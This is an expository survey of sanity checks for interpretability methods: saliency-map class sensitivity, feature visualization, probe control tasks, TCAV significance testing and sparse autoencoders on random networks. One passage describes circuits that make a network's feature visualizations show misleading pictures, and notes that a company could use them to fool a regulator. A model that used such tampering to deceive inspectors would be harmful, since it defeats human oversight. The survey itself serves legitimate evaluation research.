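Rebuffi and colleagues proposed measuring class sensitivity by comparing the map for the network's most likely class with the map for its least likely one. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), which applies the measure to time series, explains that the least likely class is used because a large dataset may have overlapping categories, and similar classes could reasonably have similar maps. It also warns that a poor score might reflect a flaw in the classifier, since a map has nothing distinctive to show if the network never learned the right features for that class.

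*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) computed the Pearson correlation between each method's maps for the most and least likely classes, using two networks and two datasets. Guided backpropagation had the worst class sensitivity. For one image, its maps for *cat*, the most likely class, and *bed*, the least likely, were almost identical. Methods that alter the input and observe the output had negative correlations because their two maps highlighted complementary regions.

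The distance between two maps can mislead where a correlation would not. In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) picked two ImageNet classes at random and computed the average distance between their maps over 1,000 images. Guided backpropagation had a small distance, as expected. Deep Taylor decomposition had a larger one, even though its two maps were the same for some images. For others, one class had a negative logit and a blank map, which is far from any map that isn't blank. A blank map may be reasonable for a class with a negative logit, but it doesn't show that the method can distinguish two classes when both have positive logits.

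A method that generated new random noise on each run would score well on all these measures, as it does on the weight test. The scores therefore need to be compared with reruns for a single class, or backed by a separate check that the highlighted pixels matter.

### The network's first and second guesses

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared the maps for a network's two most likely classes. They took 1,000 validation images for each network and dataset and kept those that the network classified correctly. For each image, they selected the top 5% of pixels in each map and computed what percentage of the selected pixels overlapped. They then tested whether the median overlap was below 50%. A small p-value means the method passes.

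They tested Grad-CAM, four of its relatives and their own method, CASE, on four convolutional networks. The p-values for ImageNet are:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | DenseNet, later layer | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
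| Score-CAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

Because the test is one-sided, a p-value close to 1 means the overlaps were typically above 50%, but Grad-CAM's p-value of 0.87 on ConvNeXt is inconclusive.

The two DenseNet columns come from the same network. In its last convolutional layer, fewer than 20 channels were active for the average class, and every method passed. In the normalization layer just after it, nearly all channels were active, and four of the five older methods failed. A test result for Grad-CAM therefore applies to Grad-CAM at a particular layer. The DenseNet passes do not seem to be an accident of training, since all the methods passed again on five copies trained from different random seeds on a smaller dataset, CIFAR-100.

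The test is easy to pass. Two random selections of 5% of the pixels would share about 5% of their pixels, so a method could pass with a median overlap of 45%, nine times what is expected by chance. Score-CAM passes on ResNet, yet Williamson and colleagues describe its maps in their ResNet examples as often visually identical or absent.

Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) had judged Grad-CAM more favourably in *Robust Explainability*. They computed rank correlations between maps of one image for its true class and for other target classes, and only Grad-CAM, of the seven methods they tried, appeared class-sensitive. The two results are compatible. Nielsen and colleagues gave a single image as an illustration and correlated whole maps, whereas Williamson and colleagues used many images, the closest rival class and only the brightest pixels. Grad-CAM may well separate distant classes but not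 close ones. The CASE experiments can't show whether it does, because they include no comparison with an unrelated class, such as the flute.

### When two classes share the evidence

The heat maps for a network's first and second guesses may be similar and both be correct. Zhang and colleagues point out that the grosbeak's blue body raises the logits for both *blue grosbeak* and *grandala*, because both species have one. Each map correctly shows what raised its own logit. On this view the problem is with the question, and someone who wants to know why the network chose one bird over the other should ask about the difference between the two logits.

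Their method, Finer-CAM, does this by subtracting a fraction of the rival's weights from the target's weights before it combines the feature maps. CASE also removes what the classes share, but by projection. It averages the gradients for the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as this average:

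corrected gradient = g − (g·r / r·r) r

where g is the target's gradient, r is the rivals' average and the dot is the inner product.

Suppose one feature map responds to the bird's body and another to its wings, and that the weights for them are (5, 1) for the grosbeak and (5, −1) for the grandala:

| | Body | Wings |
|---|---|---|
| Grosbeak, Grad-CAM | 5 | 1 |
| Grandala, Grad-CAM | 5 | −1 |
| Grosbeak, Finer-CAM (subtracting 0.6 of the grandala) | 2 | 1.6 |
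| Grosbeak, CASE with the grandala as the only rival | 0.4 | 1.9 |

Grad-CAM highlights the body for both species. Finer-CAM brings the wings almost level with the body, and CASE puts them well ahead.

To check that the new maps find the right details, Zhang and colleagues masked the top 5% of pixels and measured how much more confidence fell in the target than in the most similar class. This difference rose from 0.174 for Grad-CAM to 0.192 for the corrected version on a dataset of 525 bird species, and from 0.055 to 0.060 on a dataset of cars. The gains are small, but the correction also improved the score for the two related methods they tried, on all three datasets they report.

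CASE's low overlap is partly a result of how the method works. When the network's second guess is a class it often confuses with the first, CASE has already subtracted what the two share, and it would magnify a difference between their gradients even if that difference were noise. A more informative test is whether the selected pixels matter to the network. Williamson and colleagues removed the top 5% of pixels and measured the fall in confidence. On ConvNeXt, confidence fell by 0.205 for CASE and 0.192 for Grad-CAM, a difference that chance could explain. On DenseNet and ResNet, CASE did not differ significantly from any other method. On VGG, LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147) did better than CASE (0.132). Williamson and colleagues reply, reasonably, that the pixels that distinguish two classes needn't be the ones that most affect confidence. But that means this test gives little independent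 support for CASE's greater class sensitivity.

CASE could in principle return a blank map. If the target's gradient pointed in exactly the same direction as the average of its rivals' gradients, nothing would remain after the subtraction. Williamson and colleagues looked for this in 4,774 maps and never found it, so in practice CASE also produces a map for every query.

Shared evidence could well explain similar heat maps for two blue birds, but it is a weak explanation for a husky and a flute. An experimenter can test this explanation with a photograph for which the correct maps should differ. Deng and colleagues used one with a bull mastiff and a tiger cat. Guided backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition and PatternAttribution highlighted much the same details for both classes, even though the dog's face should support *tiger cat* less strongly than the cat's face does.

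The right map is harder to determine for a class that isn't in the image. The dog's pixels may well lower the *flute* logit, and a faithful map would then mark the same region as the *husky* map with the opposite sign. According to *Don't Get Me Wrong*, maps should be nearly inverted when a network has only two classes. Grad-CAM discards negative values, and many displays show only absolute ones, so users may see two similar pictures even though the underlying scores differ.

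*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors* defends guided backpropagation, LRP and related methods differently, arguing that their maps represent the input information the network uses in its decision, rather than a score for each pixel. Such a map could be useful even if it were the same for every class, but then nobody should present it as evidence for a particular class, such as husky.

### Optimizing an image to excite a unit

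A heat map explains the response to one photograph. Feature visualization tries to show what a part of the network responds to in general, by constructing an image that excites it as strongly as possible. The target can be a single neuron, a whole feature map or the logit for a class, and researchers call any of these a unit. The method looks for

x* = the image x that maximizes f(x) − λR(x)

where f(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty called a regularizer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimizer starts from random noise, computes how each pixel should change to increase the total, changes all the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats.

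Without a regularizer, an optimized image usually looks like noise. Researchers therefore penalize images that lack the smoothness or structure of natural ones, which makes the pictures much easier to read. But part of what people recognize in the picture then comes from the penalty and would be there for any unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) raise this worry in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, and ask whether the pictures accurately show what a network is selective for.

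The optimizer returns an image for every unit, even one that detects nothing in particular, because a continuous function of pixels with limited brightness always has a maximum. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of pixels between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The image that maximizes its output is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. If the weights are random, the image is a random pattern, which a regularizer that favours smoothness will turn into blobs.

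### What people can predict from the pictures

If an optimized image is specific to its unit, it should help people predict which photographs excite that unit. Borowski and colleagues tested this on Inception V1, an image network with many published visualizations. Participants saw two photographs and had to pick the one that strongly activated a certain feature map, while the other activated it very little. Depending on the condition, they had optimized images for that feature map to help them, natural photographs that strongly activated it, or nothing.

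The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with optimized images. Without any reference images, they were right close to 50% of the time, as expected from guessing, so they could not work out the answer from the photographs alone. The optimized images therefore carried information about their units, but we can't say the same of a guided backpropagation map of the wrong class.

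The natural photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline, did better still. Participants were right 92% of the time with them and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 participants gave the same ranking:

| Reference images | Optimized | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

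Experts did no better than lay people. It also made little difference whether the researchers chose feature maps at random or used ones that earlier work had singled out as easy to interpret, so the published examples don't seem to make the method look much better than it is.

The natural images had an advantage because they came from the same extreme end of the activation range as the photographs participants had to identify. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural inputs. They also made the task as easy as they could by pairing the most and least activating photographs, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than a typical figure. They tested only one visualization method.

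### Networks built to show the wrong picture

Success on an ordinary network does not mean that the picture has to match the unit's behaviour. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that the two came apart. They took a unit F in Inception V1 that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They then trained a small classifier E to output 1 for natural photographs and 0 for images from the optimizer, and wired these into a new unit A, roughly as follows:

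A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A responds to feathers. For an image under optimization, E is 0, so the second term is zero and the optimizer draws a donut. The classifier's job is easy, because the optimizer starts from noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph. It was right 99.49% of the time.

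Geirhos and colleagues used copies of this circuit to shuffle the optimized images among all units in the last layer, and a variant of it to make units' images show the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a different network, ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same image without any loss of accuracy. This version needs no classifier. Optimized images usually activate units far more than photographs do, so it adds a component that stays inactive until the activation exceeds any seen on natural images.

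This works only if someone tampers with the network. A company could do so to mislead a regulator who inspects its model with feature visualizations, though Geirhos and colleagues think this scenario may rarely be plausible. They present the circuits mainly as proof that the visualizations can be independent of the network's behaviour.

For untampered networks, they devised a check that compares activations layer by layer. If an optimized image for *cat* shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do on the way to the last layer. They measured similarity in each layer of the original Inception V1 by rank correlation, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimized images scored close to 0 throughout roughly the first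 two thirds of the layers. In the middle of the network, an image optimized for *cat* was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. The result may be slightly weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the unnatural colours and textures of optimized images could lower their similarity to every photograph and hide some similarity that is specific to cats. Comparing the *cat* picture with photographs of other classes would show how large this general effect is. But a picture whose middle-layer activations differ so much from those of photographs is still poor evidence about how those layers process photographs.

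They also prove that no method of reading the pictures can be reliable for every network. Even a perfect optimizer finds only the locations and values of a function's maximum and minimum. For example, two units might respond to a single brightness value between 0 and 1, both outputting 0 at brightness 0 and 1 at brightness 1. One stays near 0 until brightness 0.9 and then rises sharply, while the other does so before 0.1 and then stays near 1. They have the same maximum and minimum, but at brightness 0.5 one outputs almost 0 and the other almost 1. Any prediction for that point will be off by at least about 0.5 for one of them, so the safest guess is always the midpoint, which requires no picture.

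The theorem extends this to neural networks in general, including those trained in the usual way. The guarantee holds only under very strong assumptions, such as that the unit is a linear function of a single input. Like the impossibility theorem for heat maps, this theorem describes the worst case. Units in ordinary networks are evidently not the worst case, since participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments did much better than chance at telling strongly activating photographs from weakly activating ones.

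Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always also looking at natural images that excite the unit. They add that even using both may be unreliable, because other researchers have shown that someone with access to the model can manipulate which natural images excite the unit most.

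## Probes that find any label

Researchers also study networks through their activations, by testing what can be read from them. A probe is a small classifier trained for this purpose. To find out whether a language model represents parts of speech, a researcher runs it on sentences whose words linguists have already tagged as nouns, verbs and so on. She records the activation h for each word at one layer and trains the probe to predict the tag from it. A linear probe computes a score for each tag t:

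score for t = wₜ · h + bₜ

The probe predicts the tag with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's parameters, w and b, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Researchers usually report the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

Activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which makes it easy to fit almost any labels. A straight line can separate three points in a plane however we colour them red or blue, unless the points lie in a row. In d dimensions, the same is true of d + 1 points. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object in photographs, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it. Every probe classified all its training images correctly.

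Accuracy on new data is harder to achieve by accident, but it can still have several causes. The network may have computed the label. The label may already have been easy to read from the input embeddings, the vectors that stand for words before the first layer. Or the probe may have learned the task itself, for example by learning to map the word *the* to the label "determiner".

### Random labels for words

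Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. They gave each distinct word in a collection of English text one of 45 tags at random, and used that tag wherever the word occurred. If *cat* drew "adverb", it was an adverb in every sentence. The only way to predict these tags is to identify the word and remember its tag. They call this a control task, and define

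selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They probed the first context-reading layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The figures are percentages:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

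The probe with 1,000 hidden units was almost as good at meaningless tags as at real ones. It beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags, so the extra capacity mostly helped it memorize. A second hidden layer changed little. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, randomly switches off units during training. It slightly lowered the selectivity of the 1,000-unit probe. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units worked much better and barely reduced accuracy.

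Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy therefore may not mean that it represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses a word's identity to guess its tag.

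Hewitt and Liang do not always prefer the most selective probe. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, a probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% right and the simplest probe got 89.0%. The larger probe got 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was negative. Hewitt and Liang still allow that a larger probe may be the right choice for this task, because some information about sentence structure may not be available to a simple one.

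### Does it matter who learned the task?

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether high accuracy means that the activations encode linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call this a "false dichotomy". They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

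I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before the activation is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, cannot be lower than H(T | R), so a probe with lower error gives a closer estimate of H(T | R). On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large.

BERT, another language model from 2018, almost certainly gives different activations to any two different sentences, so in principle someone could recover the sentence from the activations. Under this definition, the activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to look for syntax in this way, because we know the answer beforehand. The argument does not depend on training, so it should also apply to a random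 network that gives different sentences different activations.

They also object to the control task itself. In real English, *love* can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has one tag, so the ideal solution is a look-up table. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore means choosing ones that are bad at memorizing, although learning a language involves a lot of memorizing. They instead compare BERT with a baseline that gives each word one fixed vector, whatever the context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The best probe reduced this to 0.23 bits with BERT's activations and 0.39 with fastText word vectors, so context gained 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of the 11 languages they tested. On labels for grammatical relations it did better in all 11, but by at most 12%.

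In Turkish, BERT's activations left more uncertainty about the labels than the fastText vectors did, 0.36 bits against 0.23. This would be impossible with perfect probes, since BERT's activation also determines the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to limited training data. Real probes therefore measure how much can be learned from a certain number of examples. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers care about "ease of extraction" and that it still needed a proper definition. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe or train the probe. A probe that memorizes a separate tag for each word makes the message long.

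Their objection is convincing against using selectivity as the only way to choose a probe, but weaker against reporting it, because readers still need to know whether a probe could have got its result from word identity alone. But low selectivity has more than one cause. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model for the tag. The probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It would rank as the worst probe in the paper by selectivity, but the paper's other evidence pointed the opposite way. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. An activation that identifies a word also determines any tag we assign to that word, even a random one.

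Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was higher by an average of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

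### Probing networks with random weights

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says high selectivity indicates that the representation encodes the property. That may be true, but the network didn't necessarily learn the encoding. Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained context-reading layer on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings. The linear probe got 96.3% of real tags right, with a selectivity of 20.6. Training the layer raised those figures only to 97.2% and 26.0.

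*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turned this comparison into a randomization test. For each of three tasks, it trained linear probes on every layer of a language model and 100 randomized versions of it.

The first task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews as positive or negative, using 1,000 sentences and BERT's activations averaged over each sentence. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. The later layers did show a clear upward trend.

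Random networks can do this because they still give different words different vectors. The average of a sentence's vectors is then a scrambled record of its words, so a probe can learn that sentences containing *awful* tend to be negative.

On 500 sentences, probes predicted parts of speech most accurately from BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only those layers did significantly better than the random networks, and that advantage was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common tag.

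In this test, probes of Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of named places. An earlier study had treated the ability to read coordinates from such models as a sign that they contain a model of the world. Each probe's score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it accounted for. The randomized versions of the model kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above.

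The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. With random layers, this fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first, and clearly better only in the late layers. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random average, partly because the random versions varied very little. Much of the geography was already in the embeddings, perhaps because the names of places in one country tend to occur in similar texts.

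The layers that failed the test still contained the information, since the probes read sentiment from BERT's activations well above chance. The random networks contained it too, and the test measures only what the trained model adds to them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that, for parts of speech, much of the information is available from the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. Failing the test also doesn't prove that training added nothing. A trained network can be better than most of the 100 random ones and still miss significance, and the upward trend for sentiment suggests that a larger experiment might find a difference.

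The paper suggests a comparison with a label that a linear probe can't read from the input words. *Refit the Probe* (2026) includes such tasks. In parity, for example, the label is whether the sequence so far contains an odd or even number of ones, which the current symbol alone doesn't determine. The real probes were at least 99.97% accurate, while control probes trained on labels shuffled between sequences stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%. This control rules out memorization by the probe, but it doesn't measure how much the network's training contributed, because it scrambles only the labels.

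### A direction for any set of pictures

Even when training has made a label easier to read, the network may not use it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV that tries to test for use. To find out whether stripes matter to the class *zebra*, a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and trains a linear probe to separate their activations at one layer. The direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary, pointing toward the striped side, is the concept activation vector v. (Researchers also add such directions to activations to change a model's behaviour.)

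For each zebra photograph, the method computes

sensitivity = g · v

where g is the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the layer's activations. A positive value means that a small step in the striped direction would raise the logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity, so 80 out of 100 gives 0.8. A score near 0.5 suggests no consistent influence.

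The method produces a vector for any set of pictures, even a randomly chosen one, as Kim and colleagues warn. To guard against this, they retrain the vector many times, typically 500, against new random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version that compares the scores with those of vectors trained to separate one random set from another. The random vectors' scores often average very close to 0.5.

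Repeating the training is a weak safeguard, because every run uses the same concept pictures. If we used 50 arbitrary photographs as the "concept", all 500 vectors would share them and would tend to point in similar directions. The average score would then rarely be exactly 0.5, and with so many runs even a small difference from 0.5 is statistically significant. For example, scores that average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10 have a standard error of 0.10/√500, or about 0.0045. The average is more than four standard errors from 0.5, so p is below 0.0001.

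### How often the test raises a false alarm

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, applied TCAV's t-test to pairs of concepts and classes that seemed unrelated: colour for the class *apron*, and texture for *great white shark*. They used GoogLeNet, an image network that Kim and colleagues had also studied. The effect was significant every time, even after correction for multiple tests.

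They proposed two changes. One was to replace the t-test with a randomization test, in which the null vectors come from shuffling the concept labels among the example pictures. The other was to take an actual step along the vector and measure the change in the class probability, instead of relying on the gradient. They call the resulting method RCAV. These are the shares of significant results for texture and sharks, before correction:

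| Test | TCAV's sensitivity | RCAV's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with random vectors | 80% | 40% |
| Comparison with shuffled labels | 60% | 13% |

After correction, RCAV had no false alarms for either pair. The choice of test matters, since RCAV's sensitivity did almost as badly as TCAV's when combined with the t-test. Pfau and colleagues explain that the scores of shuffled vectors don't follow a normal distribution and that the t-test underestimates how much they vary. Near the output, the network is close to linear, so the gradient is nearly the same for every image. Any fixed direction then raises the logit for almost all images or for almost none. The scores of random vectors there can average 0.5 even though nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1.

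Nobody knows whether these were false alarms. Pfau and colleagues chose the pairs because they looked unrelated, but GoogLeNet may use texture to recognise sharks, so some of the 60% could be real effects. The sample also seems small, since the percentages match 15 tests (three textures at each of five layers), which would make 13% two tests.

For a positive control, Pfau and colleagues raised the contrast of the cancerous images in a set of tissue scans, so that a network trained on them could use contrast as a cue. They then changed the contrast of each test image slightly and measured how much the prediction changed. Depending on the layer, RCAV correctly ranked 83–92% of image pairs by sensitivity to contrast, and TCAV 45–70%, where guessing would give 50%. This is a hard test for TCAV, which was designed for whole classes, not single images.

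Using more random pictures doesn't necessarily make the TCAV score reliable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. In most of their experiments, however, the variance of the score stopped falling. The score counts only signs, so an image whose true sensitivity is zero can switch from 0 to 1 however precisely the vector is known. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores of several runs with modest numbers of pictures.

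In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute that advice. They compute a single vector from all the pictures and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half. In their model, one setting of this function gives the same average as the split runs and no larger variance. Another setting gives the probability that the concept truly has a positive influence on an image.

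Even that probability does not reliably identify irrelevant concepts. In their model, if a concept has no influence on an image, the calibrated score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Half the time it will be below 0.25 or above 0.75. A score of 0.9 for one irrelevant concept is therefore not unusual, and a user who tries 20 such concepts should expect about two scores above 0.9.

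### Horses without horses

A vector can be stable and significant and still represent something other than the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because chief executives wear suits. A probe can easily separate pictures of chief executives from random pictures because it can use any difference between them, including clothing and setting.

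Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how well a probe can perform by relying on such associations. They first trained an ordinary probe on an image network to detect an object, such as a horse. They then collected 50 pictures without a horse that the probe had wrongly classified as containing one, and used them as the positive examples for a second probe, which was therefore never given a picture of a horse labelled as one. Across the 148 kinds of object, these second probes identified the real object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

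The two vectors for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for *sink* and *toilet*, which often appear together. Some of this similarity comes from the procedure, since the first probe selected the pictures for the second. Some of the wrongly classified pictures may also show animals that look like horses, so the second probe could have learned features that horses have. But a probe's accuracy evidently can't show whether its vector represents horses or things that resemble or accompany them.

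Kim and colleagues suggested a more demanding comparison, training the vector for stripes against dots and meshes instead of random pictures. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose scoring probes on deliberately hard examples and checking whether the part of the image the probe relies on overlaps with the object.

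## Labelled features found in untrained networks

A probe looks for a property that the researcher has already named, but a sparse autoencoder needs no names in advance. It splits a network's activations into thousands of directions, called features, and a language model then writes a label for each one. Researchers have run this procedure on untrained networks to find out how much of the result depends on what a network has learned.

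### How features get their labels

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, the sparse code, in which most entries are zero:

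z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up directions d, one for each feature:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. A popular variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries of z. A feature fires on a word when its entry in z is above zero.

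Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on the 2,304-dimensional activations of one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. That is too many features to examine by hand. In the usual procedure, as implemented in *SAEBench* (2025), a language model reads some passages in which a feature fires, with the relevant words marked, and writes a label. Another model then reads the label and 14 passages, ten of them random and four chosen because the feature fires there, and predicts which passages make the feature fire. This is called detection. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked words in a passage fit the label. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the feature fires on each word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

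The labeller has to write a label for every feature, whether or not the examples have anything in common. The nearest equivalent to leaving a feature unlabelled is giving its label a low score.

### Similar scores without training

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on trained Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each model. The first was the model before any training. For the second, they redrew all the weights at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. The third was the same as the second, except that it kept the trained embeddings.

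The study also included a noise control, which kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 randomly chosen features per autoencoder.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Their reconstruction quality was often similar too. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. This fits an earlier study of one-layer networks, where labelling scores did separate trained networks from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reported high detection scores for a GPT-2 with random weights.

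The labels can sound more sophisticated than the features they describe. One feature in a fully random Pythia fired on the word fragment *Stark* in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label was "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Even a feature from the noise control got a label, which began "Function words and occasionally nouns or proper nouns".

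*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches a model's raw dimensions for features without training an autoencoder, and this method does not always find them in random networks. In randomly initialized versions of two models, none of 175 candidate features reached the method's threshold, but in a randomly initialized version of a third, 11 did.

### What survives random layers

The features found in random networks may come from the text. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse mixture of directions, x = Dz, where z has few nonzero entries. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the sparse code z, so an autoencoder could still recover it. Text can easily be represented by such codes because any given word is absent from most positions.

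Random layers may also add sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network and measured how many features an autoencoder needed to reconstruct the output. Data built from sparse features needed far fewer than Gaussian noise did before passing through the network. Afterward the difference was much smaller, because the noise had become easier to reconstruct. Word vectors also became easier to reconstruct. Heap and colleagues leave open which of the two effects matters more in full-sized models.

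The fully random models scored high even though they had no trained embeddings. But scores fell to near chance when a word no longer had the same vector each time. Labelling therefore seems to depend on recognizable words, and the sparsity that random layers create from noise isn't enough.

The number of different words each feature responds to supports this. Heap and colleagues took the passages in which each feature fired most strongly and computed the entropy of its firing across words. A feature that fires only on *tasks* has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight words has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, so their features mostly detected one word or a few.

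Entropy can't be used as a score on its own, because the noise control had the highest values. The trained models were unusual in having some features with both high entropy and well-scoring labels. These features fired on many different words, and their labels still predicted which ones.

A high score for a random network's feature can be correct. If a feature fires on *small* and its label mentions adjectives of size, the label helps predict where the feature fires. But the score doesn't show that the network learned the concept.

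### Autoencoders that hardly learn

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. In the third, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, which largely determined where each feature fired.

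They compared these with a fully trained autoencoder on reconstruction, on labelling and on two further tests. The probing test picks the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and trains a probe on it alone. The editing test replaces some of the feature values for *Paris* with those for *Tokyo*, for example, and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. These are results for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B:

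| | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The labelling score was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their random start.

Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that their baselines match trained autoencoders. No single baseline comes closest on both probing and editing. Across two types of autoencoder and three model layers, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The results better support a narrower conclusion, that learning improves scores on these tests surprisingly little.

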